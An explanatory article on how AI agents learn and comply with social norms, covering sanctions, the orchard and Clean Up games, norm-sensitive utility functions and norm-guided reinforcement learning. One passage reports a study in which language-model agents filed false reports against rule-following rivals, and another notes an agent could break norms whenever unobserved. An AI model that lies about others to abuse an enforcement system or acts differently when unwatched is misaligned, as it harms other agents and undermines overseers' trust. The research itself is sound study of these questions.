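# Norm learning in multi-agent AI: norm-sensitive utility functions and learning norms from behaviour and sanctions

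## Norms, sanctions and the games in which agents learn them

Norm learning in multi-agent AI is the study of how an artificial agent that joins a group learns the group's unwritten rules, or norms, and comes to act on them. The group may consist of people, other programs or both. Researchers draw their account of norms mostly from law, economics and game theory. The simulated worlds where their agents encounter norms come from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward.

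*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents learn an unfamiliar community's rules, illustrates the problem with a care home. A new member of staff has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when people may change the television channel and how they line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, but the newcomer soon learns them from watching others and getting disapproving looks. A care robot in the same common room would face the same task.

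### What counts as a norm

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast define social norms as "community-based evaluations of behavior". These evaluations classify conduct as deserving approval or disapproval. They are social because members expect any representative member of the community to share them, so one person's dislike of loud shirts is not a norm, however strong. Hadfield and Weingast borrowed the idea of classification from machine learning, where a classifier is a function that sorts data into fixed categories, as a spam filter sorts e-mail.

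Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, express the same idea mathematically. They define a norm as a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. The function needs the whole history because a single moment is often not enough to judge compliance. For example, an observer can only check the rule "pay the cleaner within the next 30 steps" by looking back at what the agent did.

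A rule that classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable for members of a group is a norm only if the members uphold it by how they react. They do this mainly through sanctions, which are acts that show disapproval of another agent's behaviour and leave that agent worse off, such as penalties, refusals to trade or exclusion from the group.

Sanctions distinguish norms from physical barriers, personal habits and goals, which also produce regular behaviour. A wall stops every agent without anyone having to react. In NormGym, an agent can make a forbidden move, but a red cross then marks it for one step and it loses some reward. An agent that habitually turns left can turn right without others objecting. A goal is something an agent pursues for itself, whether or not other agents are present.

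A taste for fairness is probably the hardest case. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a built-in dislike of unequal rewards, and these agents cooperated more and sometimes punished others for taking too much. But such an agent carries the same dislike from group to group, so it doesn't have to learn anything about the group it has joined, which is the difficulty with norms.

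It can be hard to tell which acts are sanctions. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use the example of a car horn. A driver has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another driver is within earshot. In their scheme, honking counts as disapproval and staying silent counts as approval. But drivers also honk to warn each other of danger, and agents in their games use the same beam to punish a rival and to chase it away from food. The formal model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that all agents know which events are sanctions and whether they express approval or disapproval. A robot in a care home could not rely on this assumption.

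### The orchard

The usual mathematical setting for this work is the Markov game, a model in which several agents act in a shared, changing environment and each receives its own reward. It has four main parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state once all the agents have acted;
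- a reward function for each agent, which turns what happened into a number.

An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent can observe, and learns or plans to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan multiply a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, so an apple ten steps away is worth about a third of an apple now. None of the game's four parts is a norm, because they specify what agents can do and what they gain by it, but not what they are allowed to do.

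One such game, set in an orchard, has become a standard test. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues put agents on a grid where they collect apples. Picked apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the game resets.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced a widely used collection of such games, gives exact figures for a later version. With three or more apples close by, a picked apple returns with probability 0.025 per step, an average wait of 40 steps if nothing else changes. The probability falls to 0.005 (200 steps) with two neighbours, 0.001 (1,000 steps) with one, and zero with none. Picking one apple from a patch of three can therefore make the next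 one take five times as long to grow back.

A related game called Clean Up adds a river. Pollution builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples, and agents can remove it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the cleaning action has a short range, so an agent has to leave the apple orchard to use it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan merged the two games. In their version, an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, every action subtracts 0.01, and regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby and how dirty the river is.

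### Social dilemmas, free riders and the start-up problem

An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the game. When there are other agents, one of them may take the apple it leaves. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only their own reward and increased the number of agents step by step. The orchard stayed productive in all five training runs with two to four agents, but with five to seven it collapsed, because the agents quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow. Their explanation is that the picker keeps the whole apple while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so the picker's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

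This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do worse if none cooperates. In the orchard, cooperating means leaving thin patches alone and taking turns at the river. Game theorists call failing to cooperate "defecting".

Hughes and colleagues give a definition for any number of agents. In slightly simplified notation, let C(k) be what an agent earns by cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) what it earns by defecting in the same company. A group of N agents faces a social dilemma when two things hold:

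- C(N−1) is greater than D(0) and greater than C(0), so general cooperation beats both general defection and cooperating alone;
- D(k) is nevertheless greater than C(k) when k is small, when k is large, or both.

Agents may defect out of fear of being exploited or out of greed, and the two motives call for different remedies. The motive is fear if defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed if it does so when most others cooperate.

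Greed leads agents to free ride, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. Once enough agents are cleaning the river, any one of them would do better by collecting apples instead.

Fear produces the start-up problem, the difficulty of getting cooperation going when too few others contribute, or when they contribute to different ends. Vinitsky and colleagues take both terms from the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver. Clean Up illustrates the shortage of contributors, because no apples grow once pollution reaches 40%. Willis and colleagues note that in the standard seven-player game the river gets dirty faster than a single agent can clean it. The first agent to reach a badly polluted river gives up its time and gets nothing for it.

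Besides being willing to work, agents have to coordinate on which work to do. Vinitsky and colleagues built a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other. A group that divides its effort equally between the two gets no apples, however hard it works.

### How a norm can help

Sanctions change the expected reward for defecting. Suppose an agent gains three apples' worth of reward by skipping its turn at the river, but loses ten if it is sanctioned. Skipping then lowers its expected reward once the chance of a sanction rises above 30%. The agent that delivers the sanction usually gives something up too. In the game of Pérolat and colleagues, an agent can hit another with a beam that removes it for 25 steps. The target loses the apples it would have picked, and the agent that fires loses the time it spends chasing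 and aiming.

A norm can also help without changing any payoff, by giving agents a shared expectation about which of several workable arrangements the group will follow. Game theorists call an arrangement an equilibrium when no agent can gain by departing from it alone. In the orchard with two kinds of pollution, concentrating on either kind would work, but the agents need a reason to expect the same one. The norm "here we clean the red kind" provides that reason. In practice, coordinating expectations is hard to separate from changing payoffs, because a group that has settled on red still has to deal with members who would rather not clean.

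Punishment needs this kind of coordination too. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a seller who deals with two buyers and can cheat either of them. A one-period boycott deters the seller only if both buyers take part. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, and the two cannot confer, so each must guess whether the other will see a given act as an offence. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up a purchase without deterring the seller. A public classification that both consult removes the guesswork. Hadfield and Weingast add, plausibly, that a buyer will follow the shared classification only if it prohibits enough of the acts that the buyer personally objects to.

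Vinitsky and colleagues point out that norms can entrench inefficient economic systems or unfair discrimination. Many other norms are arbitrary, meaning that they are enforced but their content brings no direct benefit or harm, such as rules about what to wear on one's head. Several authors call these "silly rules". The difference between arbitrary and useful norms hardly matters to a newcomer at first, because groups may punish breaches of both equally seriously.

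### Knowing a norm and complying with it

An agent that picks a forbidden apple may not know the rule, or it may know the rule and not care. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these the epistemic and motivational aspects of norm learning, which concern what the norm is and why an agent would comply with it. The two failures look identical from outside but need different remedies. More evidence will not change the behaviour of an agent that already knows the rule, and a heavier penalty teaches little if the agent cannot tell what it was penalised for.

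An agent may comply with a norm because it faces the threat of sanctions, or because its designers made it count a violation as a loss even when nobody is looking. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan take the second approach in their framework, norm-augmented Markov games. They argue that motivation is the less pressing problem for machines, because designers can often build agents that want to comply. This argument applies to a designer's own agents but not to agents built by others, and they grant that sanctions matter wherever nobody controls the other agents' motives.

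A newcomer has two kinds of evidence about the norms, what others do and what they punish. If three agents walk past a lone ripe apple, a rule against emptying patches becomes more likely, although they may have been heading somewhere else. Sanctions are more direct evidence because they show that the group objects to something that just happened, but they don't identify the offence. If an agent is zapped just after taking the last apple of a patch, on a neighbour's land, while the river was filthy, any of those three circumstances could be the offence.

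Sanctions also become scarce when a norm works well, because a group that complies has nobody to punish. Li and colleagues had to make sure that at least one background agent broke the norm in every learning episode, so that the newcomer had something to learn from.

As Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan observe, a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive for complying with it. This makes experiments harder to interpret. If agents behave better after punishment, they may have learned the group's rule, or they may only have learned to avoid one punished move in one setting. Testing them in a new setting, where the same rule forbids different moves, helps to distinguish the two.

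A newcomer needs normative competence, which is the ability to notice sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust its own behaviour. Li and colleagues include how the agent sanctions others in this adjustment, as well as how it complies, so a fully competent newcomer would also learn what to object to in others. Normative competence does not guarantee good behaviour, because an agent could understand a group's norms perfectly and use that knowledge to break them whenever nobody is watching.

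### What robust cooperation means

A high total reward from a fixed set of agents shows little more than that those agents have learned to coexist. Cooperation is robust if it also survives newcomers, free riders, members with other norms, and abuse of enforcement, each of which can ruin a shared resource such as an orchard in a different way.

Where a stripped patch never regrows, a newcomer that has not yet learned to leave the last apple can destroy the patch before anyone corrects it, so the speed of learning matters as well as the end result. A free rider already knows the rule but breaks it, and its example may persuade others that cleaning is not worthwhile. Members with other norms can cause harm while sincerely following them. If half the group learned to clean red pollution and half learned to clean blue, each half undoes the other's work and perhaps punishes it for doing wrong.

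Abuse of enforcement is the least obvious danger because enforcement is meant to be the remedy. A group that can penalise offenders also gives its members a way to hurt competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report one another for rule-breaking, and some agents filed false reports against rivals that had followed the rules.

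## Putting norm compliance into an agent's utility function

An agent that knows a norm still needs a reason to follow it, and the most direct way to provide one is to change what the agent maximises. Economists use a utility function, which gives each available action a number, and assume that a person chooses the action with the highest number. The reward function of a Markov game serves the same purpose. In the simplest utility function, the number is the money a person ends up with. Economists began adding norms to the function because people in experiments kept acting in ways that this version ruled out.

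### What payoffs alone cannot explain

Much of the evidence comes from the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Dictators who cared only about their own money would give nothing, but many give something, and the gifts cluster at zero and at half the total. A dislike of unequal rewards, like the one Hughes and colleagues built into their agents, can explain this. A utility function that includes this dislike still depends only on payoffs, both the agent's own and other people's.

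That explanation fails when the game changes slightly. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment in which the economist John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators hand over up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50. Other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. In that version the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar. In both versions a gift of $2.50 leaves each player with $7.50, and keeping everything leaves the dictator with $10 and the recipient with $5. A utility function that depends only on final payoffs cannot rank the gift above keeping everything in one version and below it in the other.

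Other results have the same structure. Some people who share when they have to play the dictator game will pay $1 to avoid playing it. Some people tell the truth even when a lie would earn both them and the listener more. People also cooperate at different rates in the same game depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game".

Capraro and colleagues sort the findings into seven regularities. Utilities based on payoffs to oneself and others can explain three of them: sharing in the dictator game, rejecting unfair offers and cooperating in social dilemmas. They cannot explain honesty, the effects of options to take money or avoid the game, or the effects of wording. A preference for following norms can account for all seven, at least qualitatively. But this explanation is convincing only if researchers measure the norm separately, because an extra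 term in a utility function can fit almost anything if its values are chosen after seeing the behaviour.

### Adding a term for the norm

Krupka and Weber found a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008). Their model, in the form they published in 2013, adds a judgement of the action to the value of the money:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

Here π(a) is the money that action a brings and v is the value the person puts on that money. N(a) is how socially appropriate the group judges the action to be, with negative numbers for inappropriate actions, and γ is how much the person cares about social appropriateness. To measure N, Krupka and Weber asked people to rate each possible action and paid a prize to those whose rating matched the most common one. The prize gave raters a reason to report the shared judgement instead of their own.

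The ratings explain List's result. People considered keeping all the money far less inappropriate when the dictator could have taken some from the recipient. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that giving $2.50 is rated 1.4 points higher than giving nothing, and that v counts dollars. A dictator then gives if γ is above 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8. If the option to take money narrows the gap in ratings to 0.5 points, γ has to be above 5. The same dictator, with a γ of 3, therefore gives in the ordinary game but keeps everything when taking is allowed.

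Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, use the distance between what a person does and what the norm prescribes. In their example a dictator divides a pie of size 2, the norm is an equal split, and a dictator who keeps x has the utility

u(x) = x − φ · g(|x − 1|)

where φ is the person's sensitivity to norms and g grows faster and faster with the distance from the equal split. If g is the square of the distance, the best choice is to keep 1 + 1/(2φ), up to the whole pie. A dictator with φ at 0.5 or below keeps everything, one with φ at 1 keeps 1.5, and one with φ at 5 keeps 1.1. The formula therefore predicts partial compliance, but it works only where actions lie on a scale, such as amounts of money or hours of work.

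To measure φ without measuring generosity, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had people walk a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Participants started with €8 and lost €0.08 for every second they took. Each light turned green after five seconds, so waiting at all five cost €2. The instructions said the rule was to wait, but nobody gained from waiting and walking on carried no penalty. Still, 62.5% of participants waited the full time. When the instructions described the lights without stating a rule, only 12.5% did.

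The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties the loss to harm instead. In simplified notation, the norm-based utility in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) is

u = π − k · L

where k is the player's sensitivity to the norm. L is the largest loss that a violation causes to anyone other than the violator, compared with what that person would have received if the violator had complied. It is zero if nobody breaks the norm or nobody else loses by it. A player subtracts this amount whoever broke the norm, which explains why people turn down unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. If the norm is to offer $5 out of $10, a responder with a k of 1 who accepts $2 has a utility of 2 − 3 = −1, and does better by rejecting.

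The same formula changes the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without a norm, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose a norm requires cooperation with anyone who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator reduces the cooperator's payoff by 3, so the defector's utility is 5 − 3k, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when k exceeds 2/3. Defecting against a defector breaks no norm and is still the better reply. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents this change as the central effect of a norm in Bicchieri's theory.

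However, harm to others cannot account for every norm. Running a red light in the stick-figure task hurts nobody, so L is zero and the formula gives no reason to wait, yet most people waited. An agent that counted only harm would also freely break arbitrary norms, such as dress rules, and would learn from the group's reaction that the group cared about them.

### Whose judgement counts

Krupka and Weber's term N belongs to the group. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, replace it with the individual's own standard:

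u(a) = v(π(a)) + μ · P(a)

P(a) is how morally right the person thinks action a is, and μ is how much they care about doing what is right. A person's own moral view can conflict with their belief about what others find acceptable. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. The vegan may believe that most people find eating the steak acceptable and still buy the vegan meal.

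Capraro and Perc argue that personal standards explain more of what people do in anonymous one-off games than social norms do. They cite a study in which players in a dictator game who learned what a third party thought they should do gave more only when others would see their choice. By contrast, asking people to state what they personally thought was right raised donations to real charities by 44%. But other research, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people's own beliefs about right and wrong often predict their behaviour poorly, and that beliefs about what others expect predict it better. Anonymity probably accounts for much of the disagreement, because personal standards still apply when nobody is looking. Capraro and Perc themselves expect social norms to matter more in public.

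N is the term that matters for an agent joining a group, because P, like a built-in taste for fairness, gives the agent nothing to learn. A designer could still include both terms, as Bašić and Verrina's model of people does, so that the agent adapts to local rules but also gives some weight to its own standards.

The designer then needs values for N, and collecting them by survey is slow. In later work, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov calculate appropriateness from the game itself. They add up each player's dissatisfaction, the gap between what the player gets and could have got, and treat the outcome with the smallest total as the most appropriate. Capraro and Perc point out that this method always favours an outcome that is better for everyone, so it cannot explain why some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit both sides. Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, instead derives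 appropriateness by combining a person's payoff with what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

An agent new to a group could use such calculations to make a sensible first guess. But in the orchard of Vinitsky and colleagues, it would have to observe the group to learn which colour of pollution the group cleans, because either choice works equally well.

### Compliance that depends on others

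With a fixed N and a fixed γ, an agent gives a norm the same weight whether everyone else follows it or nobody does. People's willingness to follow a norm usually depends more on others. In Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers to follow a norm only if they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough people expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions for those who don't. How many count as "enough" varies from person to person. A community with strict norms of honesty would shut out a single thief, but if a large gang of thieves moved in, people in the community would stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest.

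Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found this pattern when they put people who had done the traffic-light task into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, members divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account, and every token in the group account paid half a token to each member. Without telling anyone, they put the people who had waited longer at the lights in the same groups. Both kinds of group at first contributed about 58% of their tokens. By the tenth round, the rule-followers contributed 64% and the others 29%.

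In randomly mixed groups, contributions fell from 60% to just over 40%, and how long people waited at the traffic lights did not predict how much they gave. If waiting time measured generosity, patient people should have given more in any group. It seems more likely that they contributed as long as others did. The direct evidence for this is weaker, because patient people's stronger response to others' contributions was only marginally significant.

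Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, turn conditional compliance into a formula. They modelled two experiments in which more than 600 people each played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network for 52 rounds. After each round, a player's drive to cooperate changes by

ΔU = ΔI + h · ΔN

ΔI is the material gain from cooperating instead of defecting, and h is the weight on the norm. In these experiments a player earned 7 for cooperating with a cooperator, 10 for defecting against one, and nothing when the neighbour defected. If n of a player's K neighbours cooperate, ΔI is therefore −3n/K. The norm's part depends on how salient, or relevant, the norm seems to the player:

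ΔN = w_C · (2s − 1) + w_O · n/K + w_I · s · n/K

where s is 1 if the player has just cooperated and 0 if not. The first term represents consistency with one's own behaviour, and it favours cooperating again after cooperating and defecting again after defecting. The second grows with the share of neighbours who cooperated. The third strengthens that influence for players who cooperated themselves, because earlier experiments had found that people respond to others' cooperation mainly when they have just cooperated.

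For a player who has just cooperated, one more cooperating neighbour changes the drive by (h(w_O + w_I) − 3)/K. This encourages further cooperation only if the norm term, h(w_O + w_I), is greater than 3, the extra payoff from exploiting that neighbour. If it is less than 3, the additional cooperating neighbour makes defection more attractive.

A player's accumulated drive determines the probability of cooperating in the next round, with older rounds gradually losing weight. With fitted parameters, the model reproduced the fall in cooperation from about 60% to 35% and how players' choices depended on what their neighbours had just done. For some parameter values, the model has two stable levels of cooperation, so groups with the same norm and payoffs can end up at either level depending on where they start.

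The fit does not prove that players were responding to a norm. Players could work out how many neighbours had cooperated from their own earnings, so the norm term and learning from payoffs draw on the same information. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that another team explained similar experiments about equally well with agents that learned from rewards and ignored their neighbours' actions.

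### The norm-augmented Markov game

Players in these models know what the norm is, or at least hold a settled view of it. A newcomer does not, and its objective has to allow for the possibility that a supposed rule doesn't exist. The norm-augmented Markov game of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan does this by adding three things to an ordinary Markov game:

- a set of possible norms, each a yes/no function v of an agent's history, with 1 for a violation;
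- for each agent, a prior, which is the probability it gives to each norm before it has observed anything;
- for each agent, a violation cost C(v) for breaking each norm.

The prior is the agent's probability that all the agents together will comply with v at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the tolerated violation rate. With four agents, 300 steps and an ε of 0.05, a norm counts as shared if there are at most 60 violations among the 1,200 individual checks. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors for its members.

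As the agent observes others, it revises these probabilities, and the result is its posterior. Its reward then becomes

R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) · Σ_v∈N C(v) · v(h)

R is the ordinary reward and P(N | h) is the posterior probability of a set of norms N given the history h. For each possible set, the agent adds up the penalties for the norms in that set that its behaviour would break, then multiplies the total by the set's probability. Across all sets, each norm that an action would break therefore contributes its violation penalty multiplied by the probability that the norm is in force.

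Suppose an apple worth 1 lies on a neighbour's land and the agent's penalty for violating a norm by taking it is 2. If the agent is 80% sure that the group forbids taking it, the expected penalty is 1.6, so it leaves the apple. If it is only 40% sure, the expected penalty is 0.8, so it takes the apple. Revising the agent's beliefs and planning several steps ahead with such a reward are separate problems.

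This definition produces conditional compliance without a weight that depends on other agents. When an agent often sees others break a rule, it assigns the rule a lower probability, so the expected cost of breaking it falls even though C(v) stays the same. But the prior covers only one of Bicchieri's two beliefs, the one about what agents do. It doesn't require anyone to expect or demand compliance, so an agent could mistake a common habit for a norm.

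A prior over shared norms also makes the other agents easier to predict. An agent can assume that their behaviour depends partly on rules they all follow and partly on their individual interests, instead of treating each agent separately.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also define when a set of norms is stable. In a *subjective normative equilibrium*, the agents' joint policy is an equilibrium given what each agent believes, and each agent expects to comply with the norms it believes in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. The agents may believe in different norms. For example, half of a group could be convinced that everyone cleans red pollution, and the other half that everyone cleans blue. They could meet the condition as long as they kept those beliefs and no agent expected to gain by changing its policy.

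The equilibrium becomes objective when all the agents share the same beliefs. If those beliefs concentrate on one set of norms, that set is stable. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a designer can guarantee stability by setting the violation costs high enough, provided the agents believe in the norms strongly enough and maximise R′. This holds even if the norms are useless or harmful.

### How large the violation cost has to be

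A public-goods game shows what "high enough" means. Four players each hold one unit, which they can keep or contribute. Each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gets 1.6. Each player ends up with 1.6 if all four contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 0.4 of its own unit, so a player gains 0.6 by keeping it, whatever the others do.

Suppose the norm is to contribute. An agent that is certain of the norm complies if its violation cost is more than 0.6. If the agent gives the norm a probability of 0.5, it expects to bear only half the cost, so the cost must be more than 1.2. In general, the cost must be more than 0.6/p, where p is the probability the agent gives the norm.

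The arithmetic for a fine is the same, except that the probability is now the chance of receiving it. A fine that the group imposes on one violation in five has to exceed 0.6/0.2, which is 3. This is nearly twice what a player earns when everyone cooperates. If an agent has both a violation cost C and a fine F to consider, and receives the fine with probability q, it complies when

p · C + q · F > 0.6

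An agent with a violation cost of 0.8 and a belief of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.4 from violating the norm. The fine only has to add the remaining 0.2, so a fine of just over 1 is enough at the same detection rate.

The calculation also shows a drawback of a very large violation cost. An agent with a C of 1.2 contributes once it thinks the norm is more likely than not to exist, while one with a C of 12 contributes at a belief of just over 5%. The second agent is safe to interact with, but it will also obey many rules that don't exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their learning agent 68 possible norms to consider, and an agent that obeyed every rule with a 5% chance of being real could end up willing to do very little.

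Bicchieri's formula gives another threshold. Withholding a unit reduces each other player's payoff by 0.4, so the formula subtracts 0.4k from the violator's utility. This outweighs the 0.6 gained by withholding only if k is above 1.5. If the unit returned less to each player, the violator would gain more and each of the others would lose less, so the required k would rise quickly. At a return of 0.3, it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

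### Internal cost and the fear of sanctions

When nobody is watching, q is zero and a fine of any size drops out of the inequality, but the internal cost remains. People also often comply when they are very unlikely to be caught, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as evidence against theories that explain norms by external sanctions alone. Such theories also have to explain why anyone takes the trouble to punish.

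But people's internal costs depend partly on observers. In an ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Chavez, proposers could offer an equal split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants thought both the equal split and the coin were fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know about it. When responders could not tell whether the coin or the proposer had chosen a $2 offer, keeping $8 became the most common choice. A designer can give a machine a violation cost that does not depend on who is looking, which is an advantage over relying on fines.

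A fixed internal cost lets others exploit the agent. In the public-good game, an agent that is certain of the norm and has a violation cost of 0.7 will keep contributing even if the other three stop. It then receives 0.4, while they receive 1.4 each. Withholding would raise its material payoff to 1, but subtracting the violation cost would leave it a utility of only 0.3. An agent that complies only out of fear of fines would stop contributing as soon as the fines stopped, so it would not be left contributing alone.

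Conditional compliance offers some protection against free riders. Suppose the violation cost equals the share of the other players who contribute, so that it is 1 if all three do and about 0.67 if two do. The agent then contributes when at least two others do. If all four players are meant to follow this rule and one free rides, the remaining three continue. Each of them gets 1.2, which is more than the 1 they would get if cooperation collapsed, although the free rider gets 2.2. If a second player withholds, the last two stop as well. But conditional compliance brings back the start-up problem, because a group of such agents that starts with no contributions will never begin contributing.

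In a norm-augmented Markov game, the same protection depends on the agent being able to lower its belief in a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the experienced agents in their first experiments a belief of exactly 1 in the group's norms. Bayesian updating cannot lower a probability of 1, however many violations an agent sees, so these agents would keep complying while others took advantage of them. An agent with a belief of 0.99 could still learn that the norm had lapsed.

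A fine also affects people and machines differently when they already have an internal penalty for breaking a norm. Capraro and colleagues describe a model by Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg in which a fee for not contributing can eliminate people's sense of duty. Those who pay the fee feel that they have done their part, because the organisation can use the money to buy what they failed to provide. Researchers have likewise found that paying blood donors can reduce donations. An artificial agent's internal penalty stays as designed unless further training changes it, so a fine adds to it. In a group of people and machines, the same fine could make the machines contribute more and the people less.

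## Choosing actions when norms and goals conflict

An agent whose objective penalises norm violations must still choose what to do, often several steps ahead and sometimes when every option breaks some norm. Designers can set up this choice in three main ways. They can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward and let it maximise the total, as in the norm-augmented reward function. They can have the agent first find the actions that lead to the fewest violations, then compare rewards among those. Or they can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses.

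### Penalty, ranking and limit

Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route crosses a cell that may be off limits. A detour adds three steps, each of which lowers utility by 1, and the penalty for entering the cell if it is off limits is 5. If the robot assigns probability p to the cell being off limits, the expected penalty for entering is 5p, so the robot takes the detour when 5p > 3, or p > 0.6. If the detour added six steps, the robot would cross the cell even if p were 1.

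A robot that ranks compliance first would make a detour of any length, because no saving in steps can make up for a violation. If it ranks actions by the expected number of violations, it also obeys rules that probably don't exist, as an agent with a very large penalty for violations does. For example, it would take a detour of a thousand steps to avoid violating a norm that has only a 1% chance of existing.

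With a limit, the designer removes the cell from the robot's options, and the robot takes the same detour. But when every available action breaks some norm, a robot with a ranking can still pick the action with the fewest violations, while a robot with a limit has nothing left to choose from unless the designer adds a fallback rule.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues against penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them. One example is an autonomous taxi with three ways to pick up a customer. Stopping on the road is worth 100 but breaks a parking rule. Driving to a nearby parking space at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h is worth 60 and breaks no rules. A taxi that ranks compliance first drives to the space at 50 km/h. A taxi that subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule does the same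 only if the penalty is above 40. A designer who cannot foresee how much the taxi could gain by breaking a rule cannot be sure of setting the penalty high enough.

To enforce norms by limiting an agent's actions, the designer needs to know which actions to remove. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little infer this from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator who reaches a given state takes the same action, their agent treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. In both cases, it rules out all other actions. The agent then learns the shopping task by trial and error among the remaining actions, without breaking a norm even during learning. But it also rules out harmless actions that no demonstrator happened to take, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge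 that an action the agent treats as obligatory may just be the most efficient one.

### Norm-guided reinforcement learning

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, compares all three designs in one game. The agent learns in a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with a single agent. Besides the ordinary reward for its task, it receives a second reward from a *non-compliance function*:

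R_N(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, determines whether an action is forbidden. This lets the designer state norms in general terms and add definitions and exceptions. For example, a traffic code may forbid proceeding at a red light but allow a right turn if it is safe. The designer then has to specify that turning right counts as proceeding, and define what counts as safe.

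The agent keeps two running estimates for every action in every state. Q_task is the total task reward it can expect from then on, and Q_norm is the total from the non-compliance function, so it is zero if the agent expects no violations. Neufeld tests two ways of combining them. One is a weighted sum, which works like a penalty:

Q = Q_task + w · Q_norm

The other method ranks norms above the task. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest Q_norm, then picks the one with the highest Q_task. If the agent can comply at all, both methods can find the policy that performs best at the task among those with the fewest violations, although the weighted sum does so only if w is large enough.

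Neufeld also proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies comply best. Changing the punishment from −1 to −10 multiplies every policy's violation total by ten, so their order stays the same. With a ranking, the designer therefore doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty. In the weighted sum, however, multiplying the punishment by ten has the same effect as multiplying w by ten, so the designer still has to find a large enough weight.

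The test was a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, on a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost. Winning earned 500 points and losing deducted 500. After swallowing a power pellet, Pac-Man could eat the ghost for another 200. The norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and further rules said that eating the ghost counted as eating a person, which was not benevolent. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games, then tested it on 1,000 with and without a filter that removed forbidden actions.

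| Agent | Filter during test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Trained on task and norm | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Trained on the task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on task and norm | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

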